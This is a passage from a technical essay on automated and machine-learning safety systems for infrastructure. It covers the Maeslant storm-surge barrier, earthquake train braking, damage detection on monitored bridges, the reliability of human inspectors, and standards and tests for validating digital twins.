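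Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the hundredfold gap between the design requirement and the 2003 estimate. The designers had assumed one failure probability for all the software tasks together, whereas the 2003 estimate used a separate probability for each task, the lowest of which exceeded the designers' total. The designers had also assumed a standard of safety organisation that Rijkswaterstaat had not put in place.

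Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not reach a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 closures. A 2006 study found that accepting 1 in 100 would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes, so the agency relaxed the requirement to that level. To meet it, the agency planned maintenance according to risk and formally counted repairs and workarounds by staff during a closure. This brought people back into a system whose designers had tried to do without them. If the fault tree gives 7 failures in 100 without their help, staff have to correct about six of every seven closures that would otherwise fail to reach the required 1 in 100.

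Vrancken, Van den Berg and Dos Santos Soares (2008) use the barrier's history to argue, in *Human factors in system reliability*, that designers cannot exclude people from operation or decision-making in such a system, and that reliability requires continuous improvement and advice from a variety of experts. Walraven's presentation describes an error that is hard to model, in which someone tightened all the bolts too hard. Such a mistake can weaken many parts at once, including ones meant to back each other up.

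Waasdorp listed 58 events that the official analysis may leave out and asked four experts how much various missing events might raise the probability of failure. Their average central estimate was a 5% relative increase per event, which would raise a 1% probability to 1.05%. The experts were more worried about storm conditions, because the barrier has never faced a storm as severe as the one it was designed for.

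Combining all the experts' events gave a failure probability above 30%, but Waasdorp warns against taking this figure literally. The formula counts the existing 1% risk again for every event. His results imply about 36 events, so the formula would give roughly 30% even if none of them added any risk.

Waasdorp's result on training is more useful. The official analysis assumes success rates for human interventions that nobody has checked against actual performance. Starting from a failure probability of 0.01, Waasdorp obtained 0.004 with highly trained operators and 0.09 with poorly trained ones. The higher figure is probably too high, because the fault tree gives 0.07 with no human help, so poorly trained staff would have to make matters worse. Even so, whether the barrier meets the legal limit depends heavily on how well people perform in an emergency, and Rijkswaterstaat has little evidence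 about that.

### Stopping trains and steadying buildings

Japan's high-speed railways brake trains automatically in an earthquake. Seismometers detect the first waves, which travel fast but do little damage, and the system cuts the trains' power and applies the brakes before the stronger waves arrive. For a sensor beside the track, the warning time is

t = D (1/v₂ − 1/v₁),

where D is the distance to the earthquake's source and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the first and the stronger waves. With typical speeds of 6 and 3.5 kilometres a second, a source 100 kilometres away gives about 12 seconds. A train travelling at 300 km/h and losing 1 metre per second of speed every second needs 83 seconds to stop, so it would still be moving fast when the strong shaking began. But it would have slowed by about 43 km/h. An operator who took ten seconds to confirm the alarm would lose most of that benefit.

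Active dampers reduce the swaying of tall buildings in wind and earthquakes. Sensors measure the motion, and a motor drives a heavy mass near the top of the building to counteract it. In the simplest version, the force is proportional to the building's speed:

m x″ + c x′ + k x = F − g x′.

Here x is the building's sideways displacement; x′ and x″ are its speed and acceleration; m, c and k are its mass, damping and stiffness; and F is the wind force. The controller adds g to the natural damping c, so the swaying dies down faster. It has to adjust the force many times a second, which no person could do. If an error reversed the sign of g, the damper would amplify the swaying. The motor's maximum force limits the harm, and engineers normally design the building to stand without the damper.

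### What an automatic bridge closure would lack

The table compares these systems with a bridge that closes automatically when a learned program estimates too much damage.

| System | Action | Trigger | Time to act | Effect of a needless action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maeslant barrier | Close the gates | Forecast water level | Hours | Ships cannot pass |
| Earthquake braking | Stop the trains | Measured ground motion | Seconds | Delays |
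| Active damper | Move a mass | Measured swaying | Less than a second | Wear and some extra motion |
| Bridge closure | Stop the traffic | Estimated damage | Unknown | Detours and delays |

Closing a bridge is as narrow an action as the others, and engineers can estimate what a needless closure costs, but the decision may not be urgent. Automation gains little if damage grows over months and an engineer has time to examine the evidence, but a person may be too slow if prestressing steel is about to fail without warning. Extreme urgency is not essential for automation. The barrier's operators would have hours to decide, but its designers automated the decision because they expected people to make more errors than software.

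The more serious difference is that engineers wrote down how forecasts lead to closure at the barrier, so anyone with access to the documents can dispute each step. On the bridge, engineers could write down the damage limit at which traffic stops, but the program would have learned from data how to estimate damage from vibrations. No short list of requirements defines what damage looks like in the signals of a particular bridge.

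Engineers can also check water forecasts against measured levels. Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues did this for 16 years of forecasts, using a tide gauge near the barrier. At about two high tides a day, that period gives more than 11,000 chances to find an error. Inspectors rarely learn a bridge's true strength, and few monitored bridges ever reach a dangerous state, so the owner would know the consequences of a missed warning but not how often to expect one.

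Rijkswaterstaat has been more cautious with newer models at the same barrier. The 16-year comparison tested a probabilistic model that advises staff whether the water will stay low enough for safe maintenance. False alarms made up 33.1% of its outcomes. That is tolerable for maintenance advice, where a false alarm wastes working time, but it would be much less so if each one closed the port. Ponsioen (2023), in *Investigation and development of a Digital Twin for the Maeslant barrier*, describes a prototype that helps staff analyse past closures, share knowledge and spot abnormal pumps. This prototype is the system at the barrier called a "digital twin", and it is not used to decide when to close.

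### A learned estimate behind a verified rule

Supporters of automation can reply that engineers need to verify only the rule that acts on the learned program's estimate, not the program itself. The rule could be simple, such as "turn the lights red if estimated capacity falls below the limit or if no estimate arrives for ten minutes, and let only an engineer reopen the bridge". With the methods used for BesW, engineers could prove that a low estimate always leads to a red light and that the light never turns green without an engineer's command, however the program arrived at its estimate.

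The reply is right about the rule, but the proof would not cover the learned program's estimate, which the rule relies on. If the program reports a failing bridge as sound, the verified rule keeps the bridge open, as specified. Suppose the program misses 5% of dangerous states and the rule fails once in 100,000 times. The whole system then misses about 5.001% of dangerous states, and perfecting the rule would lower that by only about 0.001 percentage points. Reducing the 5% requires testing the program on real damage.

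A safer design would let the learned program close the bridge but never keep it open. Traffic would still stop whenever measured strain or deflection exceeded a fixed limit, whatever the program estimated, and inspections would continue as before. A missed warning would leave the public no worse off than without the program, and the main drawback would be needless closures. This protection lasts only while the owner keeps the other safeguards. If reassuring estimates lead the owner to inspect less often or admit heavier lorries, a missed warning can again lead to deaths, even though the rule works as its designers proved.

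## How reliably machine learning detects damage in real structures

Few machine learning models have been tested on real bridge damage, so there is little evidence of how often they miss it. The neural networks in the Hörnefors study identified the correct state in 91.39% of simulated cases, but a simulation leaves out much of what changes a bridge's vibration in service. Weather alone can change the vibration more than serious damage does.

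### Why weather resembles damage

In the formula for a mass on a spring, small changes in the stiffness k and the mass m alter the frequency f by

Δf/f ≈ ½ (Δk/k − Δm/m).

When asphalt or ballast (the stones under a railway track) freezes, it makes a bridge stiffer and raises its natural frequencies. Vehicles and rainwater add mass and lower them. If rain adds 2% to the mass, the frequencies fall by about 1%, as they would if the bridge had lost 2% of its stiffness.

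The best-known measurements of this effect come from the Z24 bridge in Switzerland, a three-span concrete bridge that was in fairly good condition, according to ISHMII, a professional society for structural monitoring. Researchers recorded its vibration for almost a year, then deliberately damaged it in 1998, shortly before its demolition. Air temperatures ranged from −9 to 36 °C. *On topological data analysis for structural dynamics* (2022) reports that temperature changed the bridge's natural frequency by about 30%, while damage changed it by about 7%. An alarm triggered by any 7% change would therefore have gone off in ordinary winter weather.

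Peeters and De Roeck (2001), in *One-year monitoring of the Z24-Bridge*, modelled how each frequency of the undamaged bridge varied with temperature. They treated a new reading as suspicious if it fell outside the model's confidence interval. In its simplest form, the rule is to raise an alarm when

|f − m(T)| > z s,

where m(T) is the expected frequency at temperature T, s is the scatter that temperature does not explain, and z determines how rare false alarms should be. If s is 1% of the frequency and z is 3, a single reading will usually not reveal damage that shifts the frequency by less than 3%.

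The scatter can also depend on the weather. KW51, a 115-metre steel railway bridge near Leuven in Belgium, has been a common test case since researchers monitored it from October 2018 to January 2020. One of its frequencies clearly rises in the cold, and *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026) attributes this to frost in the ballast. Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss (2026), in *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring through Conditional Covariances*, report that the frequencies also vary much more in the cold, so methods that correct only the expected value produce clusters of false alarms in winter. They used a measure that corrects both:

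D² = (x − m(w))ᵀ Σ(w)⁻¹ (x − m(w)).

Here x is the list of measured frequencies, w describes the weather, m(w) lists the frequencies expected in that weather, and Σ(w) describes how much each frequency normally varies in it and how the frequencies vary together. A given deviation produces a smaller D in weather that normally causes wide scatter. This correction largely removed the winter clusters at KW51, but if the scatter of a frequency doubles in frost, damage has to shift that frequency twice as far to produce the same D.

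### Why examples of real damage are scarce

A program could learn to tell frost from damage directly if it had many labelled examples of both. But examples of damage are scarce, because owners repair serious damage when they find it and no one would let a bridge in use deteriorate to supply data. Examples from one bridge also may not apply to another, because bridges differ so much that similar cracks may affect their vibration differently.

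Researchers therefore keep returning to the same few demolished or disused bridges. Impraimakis and Palkanoglou (2025), in *A generative adversarial network optimization method for damage detection and digital twinning*, tested a deep-learning method on the 17 damage scenarios, including cut tendons, staged at Z24 about 27 years earlier. *Ponte Moesa Campagnola* (2025) describes another Swiss road bridge, out of service since 2019, which researchers damaged in stages while recording vibration and strain for four days. Such a short test can show whether a program detects damage, but provides little evidence of whether it can distinguish damage from the effects of weather over a year.

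The usual substitutes for real examples are simulations, laboratory models and recordings of the healthy bridge.

*Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks* (2025) applies a program trained on simulations to recordings from the Méndez-Núñez Bridge in Spain. The researchers took eight days of measurements from October 2023 and scaled down the recorded frequencies for the last four days to imitate damage. The program distinguished this imitated damage from temperature effects and placed it in the correct region. When it used frequencies alone, however, it also tended to report damage in the matching region on the other side of the bridge.

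A simple beam of length L shows why. If a short stretch of length s, at distance x from one end, loses a small fraction α of its bending stiffness, the nth frequency changes by about

Δf/f ≈ −α (s/L) sin²(nπx/L).

The squared sine is the same at x and at L − x, so the frequencies of a symmetrical beam cannot be used to identify which half is damaged. Measuring how each part of the deck moves can identify the damaged half. Local damage can also have very little effect on the frequencies. According to the formula, a 10% loss of stiffness over 2 metres at the centre of a 40-metre span lowers the first frequency by only 0.5%.

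*Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) uses laboratory models. In transfer learning, a program reuses what it learned from one structure on another, and in the active version it also selects which new readings an engineer should label. The researchers measured three small bridges, cooling one to −15 °C and another to −5 °C. They also recorded the effect of adding masses of 21.6 or 64.4 grams at the centre and away from it. This let them study cold and structural change separately, which is rarely possible outdoors. But an added mass only simulates a crack, and a laboratory bridge has no traffic or wet ballast.

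Neither experiment measures how much accuracy a program loses when applied to real damage on a bridge in service. The tests on the Spanish bridge used a real structure but not real damage, and the laboratory tests used only models.

### One detector on three bridges in service

A program trained only on healthy recordings is easier to test on real events. Yan (2026), in *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring*, tested one with public data from three bridges. The program turns each minute of vibration from each sensor into an image of the energy at each frequency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns that recur in images from the healthy bridge. The program then reconstructs each new image from those patterns and raises an alarm if the average squared error is unusually large.

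| Bridge | Real change | Minutes flagged in changed state | Minutes flagged in reference state |
|---|---|---|---|
| KW51, Belgium | Weak connections, later strengthened | 35.37% | 1.11% |
| Vänersborg, Sweden | Fracture of one member | 2.25% | 4.31% |
| Chillon, Switzerland | None | n/a | 0.56% |

The weak connections at KW51 affected the whole bridge, and strengthening them shifted its frequencies by 0.3% to 2.7%. At Vänersborg, a crack spread through one member of the counterweight truss of a lifting railway bridge. The detector missed it almost entirely and flagged fewer minutes after the fracture than before. A common performance measure is the probability that the detector rates a random minute from the changed state higher than one from the reference state. This was 0.925 at KW51 and 0.620 at Vänersborg; guessing would give 0.5. Yan used only the five accelerometers at Vänersborg,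 and suggests that its sixteen strain gauges or a model of the opening sequence might work better.

The false alarm rates, though low, also produce too many alarms for any owner to send an inspector each time, let alone close the bridge. KW51 has six usable sensors, each producing a decision every minute, so a rate of 1.11% means about 96 false alarms a day. At Chillon, 0.56% across eleven sensors would mean about 88.

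Averaging over many readings helps. Yan averaged the scores in each five-minute recording from KW51, and 49 of the 185 recordings made before the strengthening exceeded the threshold, while none of the 18 made afterwards did. A slightly lower threshold would have separated the two groups completely, but Yan could find that threshold only by comparing both groups. Eighteen recordings are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a detector that wrongly flagged 15% of healthy recordings would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18.

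The test was also not blind. Yan's first version used the same settings for every bridge and detected neither real change. Yan then chose new settings for each bridge using what was already known about the changes, and reports this openly. An owner cannot adjust the software this way for damage that is still unknown.

Yan also reversed the chronological order in the KW51 test, training the program on data from the strengthened bridge in January 2020 and testing it on data from the weaker bridge in January 2019. An owner who had installed the system in 2019 would have trained it on the weak connections, and it would have classified them as normal. "Healthy" data reflects the bridge's condition when monitoring began, whatever that was, so someone has to establish that condition by other means.

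Yan also trained a much larger model, a Vision Transformer neural network with 34.3 million parameters, on the same recordings. With the false alarm rate held at 1%, it flagged 8.68% of the changed minutes at KW51, compared with 38.52% for PCA. The network had only 1,620 training images from that bridge, so its low detection rate may be due more to the shortage of data than to a general weakness of neural networks.

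### Conditions missing from the training data

Neumann and colleagues tested several programs on the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg bridge, a 50-metre concrete bridge over a motorway near Hamburg. They trained the programs on strain, temperature and humidity readings from July 2023 to the beginning of February 2024. From 22 February, they placed large sandbags on the bridge to simulate a structural change, increasing the weight from 680 to 2,160 kilograms.

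The researchers set each alarm limit so that one in 1,000 training readings exceeded it. At that rate, the roughly 3,000 ten-minute intervals in the three weeks before the first sandbag was placed would have produced about three false alarms. A simple model produced 13, and a more flexible model, in which the effect of one weather variable could depend on another, produced 65. The flexible model also gave fewer correct alarms than the simple one once the sandbags were in place.

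Neumann and colleagues suggest this may have happened because those weeks brought combinations of temperature and humidity that were rare or absent in the training data. The flexible model had learned details that it could not reliably extend to new weather. One such combination at KW51 is high temperature with high humidity, which *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) describes as rare in Belgium.

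The software calculates a score in any weather, which is dangerous because the score looks the same whether or not the training data covered those conditions. An owner can require the software to flag readings from unfamiliar conditions. It has to check the variables together, because a temperature and a humidity that are each ordinary may never have occurred at the same time. At Chillon, the training and test recordings came from the same months, March to June, at 7 to 26 °C, so the low false alarm rate there doesn't show how the detector would perform in freezing weather.

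### What programs can learn from photographs

A photograph records damage directly instead of its effect on vibration, so temperature matters much less. However, pictures taken months apart are hard to compare because a drone never returns to exactly the same position. *Long-term monitoring of damage progression using multi-view images from routine inspections* (2026), from Seoul National University of Science and Technology, addresses this with software that builds a three-dimensional model of the bridge from the first set of photographs and aligns later ones with it. The software then groups the pictures that show the same damage, maps them onto common coordinates and uses satellite positioning to convert pixels into physical areas.

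The researchers tested the system for 120 days on a prestressed concrete bridge in service. It tracked cracks, spalling and water leakage, and measured the damaged area with a maximum error of 4.61%. According to Geo Week News' *Seoul National University of Science and Technology Develops an AI Framework*, that error is relative to manual measurements, and the method works best on fairly flat surfaces.

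This level of accuracy is useful for tracking a known patch of damage. But if the errors in two surveys had opposite signs, the system could show almost 10% growth where there was none, so engineers should be cautious about small changes. The 4.61% figure is a measurement error, not a failure rate, and doesn't account for cracks the system missed or stains it mistook for cracks.

An engineer also needs to know which part of the bridge a crack is in to judge how serious it is. The same crack may be harmless in a parapet and urgent in a main girder. *A Structure-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Automated Bridge Inspection* (2026) notes that most image-based programs identify the type of damage without considering the structural member, and proposes combining one network that identifies members with another that detects damage.

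### How reliable human inspectors are

These results should be compared with those of real inspectors, who also miss a great deal. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 American state agencies did inspection tasks on seven test bridges. In routine inspections, they gave the same part of a bridge up to five different condition ratings. The study predicts that 68% of ratings will be within one point of the average and 95% within two. The American scale runs from 0 to 9, and a rating of 4 or lower counts as poor. A bridge part with an average rating of 5 could therefore easily be classed as poor or satisfactory, depending on the inspector.

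The Federal Highway Administration concluded that even in-depth visual inspections were unlikely to detect the specific defects for which agencies order them.

Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, measured how reliably inspectors find fatigue cracks, which grow under repeated loading. They built a test bridge at Purdue University from steel pieces with known defects. Thirty working inspectors examined 147 painted pieces at close range from a lift, looking for 70 cracks between about 1 and 14 centimetres long.

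On average, the inspectors found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65%, with individual results ranging from 31% to 86%. They also reported an average of 90 cracks where there were none, so only about one in three reports was correct. More experienced inspectors did not do better. From the ground, where some cracks were out of sight, the first 11 inspectors found an average of 4%, and the researchers dropped that part of the test.

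Longer cracks were easier to find. The probability of detection reached 50% at a length of 2.5 centimetres and 90% at 14 centimetres. A standard curve through those two points is

P(a) = 1 / (1 + (2.5/a)^1.28),

where a is the crack length in centimetres. It gives about 82% for a crack of 8.3 centimetres, yet all 30 inspectors missed a crack of that length at the edge of a weld. If each had really had an 82% chance of finding it, so many misses would have been practically impossible. Some cracks are evidently hard for everyone to see, and sending a second inspector will not reliably catch what the first one missed.

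### What a fair comparison would require

The inspectors' 65% and Yan's 35.37% measure performance on different tasks, so they don't show that people are nearly twice as good. The inspectors searched for individual cracks during a single visit, while the program classified minute-long segments of vibration data from a bridge with a widespread weakness. The program can check thousands more segments before the next inspection, but this helps little if it cannot detect that kind of damage at all.

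A better test could build on Campbell and colleagues' test bridge. People and programs would examine the same structure, whose defects the organisers had established independently. The structure would have many more sound parts than damaged ones, and the organisers would count false reports as well as misses. They would plot the detection rate against damage size, because an average rate depends heavily on how many large cracks the test includes.

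For vibration monitoring, the structure would also have to stand outdoors for at least a year, and the developers would have to finalise their settings before any damage appeared. The organisers could then compare how often each method correctly warned of damage before it became dangerous, and how many needless visits it caused. They should also test inspectors working with the program's output, since most owners would use the program that way. Such a test would be expensive, but many developers could use the same decommissioned bridge at once.

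Even this would not be completely realistic, because the inspectors at Purdue knew that researchers were watching and that there were cracks to find. On an ordinary bridge with few or no cracks, they might look less carefully but also report fewer cracks that aren't there.

### Errors and the authority a program can safely have

An overall accuracy figure combines errors with very different consequences. How serious each error is also depends on what the program's output is allowed to determine.

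| Error | If the output only directs inspections | If the output determines closures, repairs or weight limits |
|---|---|---|
| Missed damage | A scheduled inspection may still find it | Heavy traffic may continue on a weakened bridge |
| False alarm | An inspector makes a wasted visit | The bridge closes needlessly |
| Wrong location | An inspector may search a sound area and dismiss the warning | Crews may repair the wrong part |
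| Confident output in unfamiliar conditions | Many visits may be wasted, or a needed one left out | Several bridges may close in the same cold spell, or stay open when they should not |

The last error is a particular problem for a road authority with many similar systems. Ordinary false alarms on different bridges are largely independent, but a frost unlike any in the systems' training data could affect all of them on the same night.

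Current evidence supports using machine learning to measure known surface damage on flat concrete between inspections. It also supports using vibration data to flag a possible change across a whole bridge, if the training data cover a full year of weather and the software combines many readings before issuing an alert. An engineer can then order an inspection, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary visit. For damage in a single member, sensors close to that member are a better choice than a general vibration detector. Evidence from real damage is too limited to let a program determine its location or severity without an engineer's check, or to let a machine learning estimate alone decide whether a bridge stays open.

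Using the absence of alarms to justify fewer inspections is risky. Yan suggests that a bridge that triggers no alarms could go longer between inspections, which would save money and fits American rules that base inspection intervals on risk. But at Vänersborg, about 98% of the minutes after the fracture passed without an alarm, compared with about 96% before it. A minute without an alarm was therefore no evidence that the bridge was sound, and an owner who postponed an inspection because of it would have missed a chance to find the crack.

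## Validating and testing a twin that influences decisions

Developers usually test a trained model on held-out data, which are recordings they did not use for training. A good score shows that the model can predict similar recordings, which for a bridge mostly come from ordinary days. A prestressed girder barely sags when its first wires break, so a model that overlooks those breaks could still predict the daily deflection to a fraction of a millimetre, and the held-out data would not expose the error.

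Validation means checking that a model represents the real structure well enough for a stated use, so a model can pass for one use and fail for another. Suppose a model overestimates the strength of every girder by 10%. An owner who uses it to rank the girders for inspection still gets the right order. If she uses it to set weight limits, a bridge that can safely carry 40-tonne lorries gets a limit of 44 tonnes.

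*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly notes that a model sufficient for monitoring may be inadequate for predicting what an intervention will do. *System Effects in Identifying Risk-Optimal Data Requirements for Digital Twins of Structures* (2023) applies this idea to design. It recommends choosing a twin's components to suit the decision they will support, and buying sensors because they should improve risk management, rather than to make the model qualify as a digital twin.

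### Credibility, influence and consequence

The more a decision relies on a model, and the worse a wrong decision would be, the more evidence the model needs. *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, sets out a framework for medical devices based on this principle. It was published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME's later worked example, *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026), uses a model to identify the worst-case size of one part of an artificial knee for fatigue testing. A bridge owner could similarly use a twin to choose where to put the weights in a load test. The model still has some influence in such cases, because a wrong choice would leave the weakest part untested.

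NASA uses the same two factors, the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of the decision, to determine how critical an analysis is. Its current *Standard for Models and Simulations*, NASA-STD-7009B, replaced 7009A in March 2024. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, an appendix to the standard combines the factors into three levels. A project must apply the standard at the red level and may choose to at yellow, while green is the lowest level. The revised version of the accompanying handbook (NASA, 2026) adds an appendix on use statements.

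The NASA standard scores a model's credibility from 0 to 4. ESRD, a simulation software company, objects that the scores reflect the maturity of the process, not the prediction error for a particular decision. ESRD has a commercial interest, but its objection is sound because a carefully documented model can still be 10% wrong. According to an older NASA page, the standard also did not apply to models embedded in control software, which came under the agency's software rules. An owner who uses the framework for a twin that operates traffic lights would therefore need rules for the software as well.

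The principle is easy to apply to bridges, although ASME and NASA did not write these documents for them. The table applies it to one bridge model with three uses.

| Use | Influence on the decision | Possible result of an error | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule extra inspections | Low, if regular inspections continue | A wasted visit, or damage that waits for the next regular inspection | Rankings that agree with past inspection findings |
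| Advise a weight limit | High, unless an engineer also calculates the limit | Lasting overload, or needless detours | A load test near the proposed limit, a stated error margin and an independent check |
| Trigger closure | Nearly total | A collapse under traffic, or a needless closure | All of the above, plus tests on real damage, sensor failures and response time, and a long trial run |

Influence here means the model's effective authority. If the owner starts to skip regular inspections because the twin reports no problems, that authority has grown, and the evidence collected for the original use is no longer enough. The owner can reduce the evidence needed by keeping independent safeguards in place.

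*Monitoring-Supported Value Generation for Managing Structures and Infrastructure Systems* (Kamariotis, Chatzi and colleagues, 2024) notes that safety requirements are usually strict and prescriptive, whereas owners have some latitude in how they keep a structure serviceable. A twin can therefore be used more easily in serviceability decisions, but success there would not validate it for safety decisions. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) likewise holds that one medical twin may support several types of claim, each of which needs its own evaluation.

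### Guidance for AI and for digital twins

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) concerns safety functions, meaning functions that prevent harm, such as a signal that stops traffic. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

TR 5469 grades AI by its role in the safety function. Usage level A is for AI inside the function, and level B is for AI that engineers use only to develop the function. Level C is for AI outside the function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI that is separate enough to have no effect on it. Another scale grades the technology itself. In class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In class II, engineers can fill the gaps in those standards with other available methods, and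 in class III, no adequate set of methods is known.

A learned estimate that turns a bridge's traffic lights red would be at level A. A program that ranks inspections would probably be at level C, because a poor ranking could leave more undetected damage for the closure system to catch. A network that infers damage from vibration is unlikely to belong in class I, because nobody can fully specify what damage looks like.

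As the certification company Nemko explains, TR 5469 offers guidance but imposes no requirements. Requirements are planned for a successor, TS 22440. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered the part that will contain them, and in April 2026 it closed the comment period on a draft of another part, which gives examples.

The certification company DNV publishes a recommended practice for digital twins, DNV-RP-A204. DNV developed it with the engineering company TechnipFMC for the oil and gas industry and released the first edition in 2020. The current edition, *Assurance of digital twins* (2023), covers the maturity of the organisations that build and maintain the twin, the quality of the twin, the risk of relying on its information, its integration, and its operation and maintenance. The requirements depend on how critical the application is, according to DNV's *Taking digital twins from hype to real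 value*.

According to OMAE's conference programme *Digital Twin Applications to Offshore Systems*, DNV's framework also grades twins from descriptive to fully automated to set quality assurance requirements. Like other capability scales, it does not measure how much people rely on a twin. DNV covers the models inside a twin in separate documents. *Assurance of simulation models* (2021) bases the required level of confidence in a model on the risk of its use, but leaves data-driven models to DNV-RP-0510. A bridge twin that combines a finite element model with a neural network could therefore come under three DNV documents.

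DNV also has a commercial interest in the practice. Its *Supporting your organization with digital twin implementation* offers advice on applying the practice, and its *Cognite Response* describes an assessment of a commercial data platform against it. Such an assessment can show that a company has sound processes, but it cannot replace measuring how often a twin misses a crack.

An assurance case can connect general requirements to evidence about a particular twin. Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* describes it as a structured argument that supports a top-level goal with specific claims, each linked to evidence. For a bridge, the goal might be "this twin may advise on the weight limit". One claim could be that the twin predicts strain to within 5% for lorries of up to 40 tonnes, with a load test report as evidence. A reviewer can quickly see which claims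 lack evidence.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports using this method because existing guidance was insufficient for air traffic twins with learned components. Its assurance case covers only the twin's accuracy and fidelity, which the researchers consider prerequisites for the safety assurance that operational use would require.

### Tests that an owner can run

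Makers of industrial machines commonly test monitoring by simulating a whole system's working environment and injecting faults. Kamariotis and colleagues consider such tests practically infeasible on full-size structures. Bridge owners therefore have to combine several weaker tests of the twin's estimates, in addition to any formal verification of the rule that acts on those estimates.

In a **controlled load test**, engineers put known weights on a bridge and compare the measured response with the twin's prediction. The test is most informative if they record the prediction beforehand and choose loads for which rival models predict clearly different results. If a sound girder should sag by 12.0 millimetres and one with many broken wires by 12.1, a sensor accurate to 0.2 millimetres cannot distinguish them. A load test can prove the bridge's strength that day, as at Bad Schandau, but it covers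 only the loads and positions the engineers tried, and it does not show whether the twin would detect damage later.

Deliberately damaging a bridge due for demolition, such as Z24, can provide real damage of known size and location. But crews can cut a tendon in minutes, whereas corrosion may take decades, and such tests are usually too short to include every season. Damage scenarios on the same bridge are also not independent trials. Seventeen of them provide plenty of evidence about that bridge, but little more than one would about whether a program works on bridges in general.

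Engineers can test a bridge's digital twin by injecting sensor faults into a copy of its data stream. They can freeze a reading, add a slowly growing offset, shift one sensor's clock or delete an hour of data, and can run thousands of such cases. These tests show whether the software flags the fault and whether a rule such as "close if no estimate arrives for ten minutes" works from end to end. A slow change that imitates deterioration is also worth adding, because software that corrects for ageing sensors may remove that change too. The signals are invented, so passing these tests is not evidence that the twin can detect a real crack.

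**Replay of past events.** Engineers feed recordings of a real event into the twin in their original order, withholding everything recorded later. For the replay to be fair, they must also fix the settings first. The tests by Yan and by Li and colleagues did not fully meet these conditions, which probably made the software look better than it was. A replay can show when a warning would have appeared, but not what people would have done about it. Replays are also possible only for damage that occurred on a bridge with working sensors.

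One way to test a twin is to run it on live data for a year or more while people make decisions as before, without acting on its output. The owner learns how often sensors fail, how many alarms occur in real weather and how often the twin disagrees with inspectors. The trial is unlikely to show how often the twin misses serious damage, because none may occur during that time, and it does not show how engineers would respond to the warnings. The owner also needs a plan for warnings of imminent failure, which nobody could responsibly ignore. Someone has to read the severe alarms, and any case in which that person intervenes can no longer be used to compare the twin with existing practice.

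Kamariotis and colleagues suggest introducing monitoring gradually. The owner first writes down the current maintenance strategy and simulates intermediate strategies that combine inspections with monitoring. She then adopts one of these and adjusts how far she relies on monitoring according to how well it works in the field. They add that verification and validation of structural health monitoring are not yet well understood, and that openly shared data from full-scale structures may help most.

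### Keeping a model valid in service

A twin that passed every test can later become invalid as the bridge ages, sensors wear out or traffic changes. Chen and colleagues place continual validation both during operation, to determine whether the model needs an update, and after an update, to determine whether the new model may influence decisions.

The usual check in operation compares predicted and measured responses under the same inputs. A common measure is the root mean square error,

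RMSE = √( Σ (y − ŷ)² / n ),

where y is a measured value, ŷ the prediction and n the number of readings. Chen and colleagues point out that this error may be only weakly related to how well the whole system performs. The readings also cover only the conditions that happened to occur, while an offline test can cover the full range systematically. Timing causes a further problem. Frequent checks can overreact to brief disturbances, and averages over long periods can hide the beginning of a lasting change.

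Drift detection is designed to find lasting changes. In Chen and colleagues' definition, drift has occurred between two times if

P₀(x, y) ≠ P₁(x, y),

where P is the joint probability distribution of the inputs x and outputs y. Sometimes only the inputs change, for example when heavier lorries start to use a bridge. In concept drift, the relationship between input and output changes, so that the same lorry at the same temperature produces a different strain.

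The simplest detectors track prediction errors. One of them, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable individually. In its one-sided form, it calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Here e is the latest error, measured in units of its normal scatter, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting shift of one unit triggers an alarm after about 10 readings on average. A rule that waits for a single error above three units would take about 44 readings and give false alarms at a similar rate. These figures assume independent readings, and readings taken minutes apart on a bridge are not independent.

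Error-based detectors react only after predictions have worsened. Other methods compare recent data with an older reference sample, which can reveal a change sooner but may require a lot of data and computation. They can also be slow to detect gradual change, because each sample closely resembles the one before it. A third approach measures how strongly new observations conflict with individual model parameters, so it can indicate which part of the model no longer fits.

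Chen and colleagues stress that detecting drift does not prove that the model has become inadequate for its task, so a drift alarm should lead to validation. In one of their examples, additive manufacturing, the twin helps to control a process, and drift makes good control harder. On a monitored bridge, the drift may be the damage that the owner installed the twin to find, and retraining the model would then hide it, just as relearning a trigger level can. Before anyone updates the model, an engineer should establish whether the structure, the sensors or the surroundings changed.

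Most existing systems either stop the machine to validate an updated model or put the model into service unchecked, on the assumption that it has improved. Chen and colleagues describe a safer arrangement that keeps two copies of the model. The live copy supports decisions while the software updates the idle one. The idle copy replaces the live one only after it meets set criteria on new data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee accuracy in future conditions. It is also unclear how much evidence an update needs, because the new data are limited and successive readings are correlated.

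This arrangement can fail on a damaged bridge, because the idle model may pass by adapting to the damage and predicting the new strains better than the live model. The owner should therefore also repeat a fixed set of older tests, including replayed damage, injected faults and load tests. If the live model flagged a recorded fracture that the idle model misses, the idle model should stay out of service. These tests should cover the whole chain from sensor to alert, since Chen and colleagues warn that evidence about separate components does not guarantee that the whole system works. The owner should also repeat them after adding or removing a sensor, because the change can weaken earlier validation evidence.

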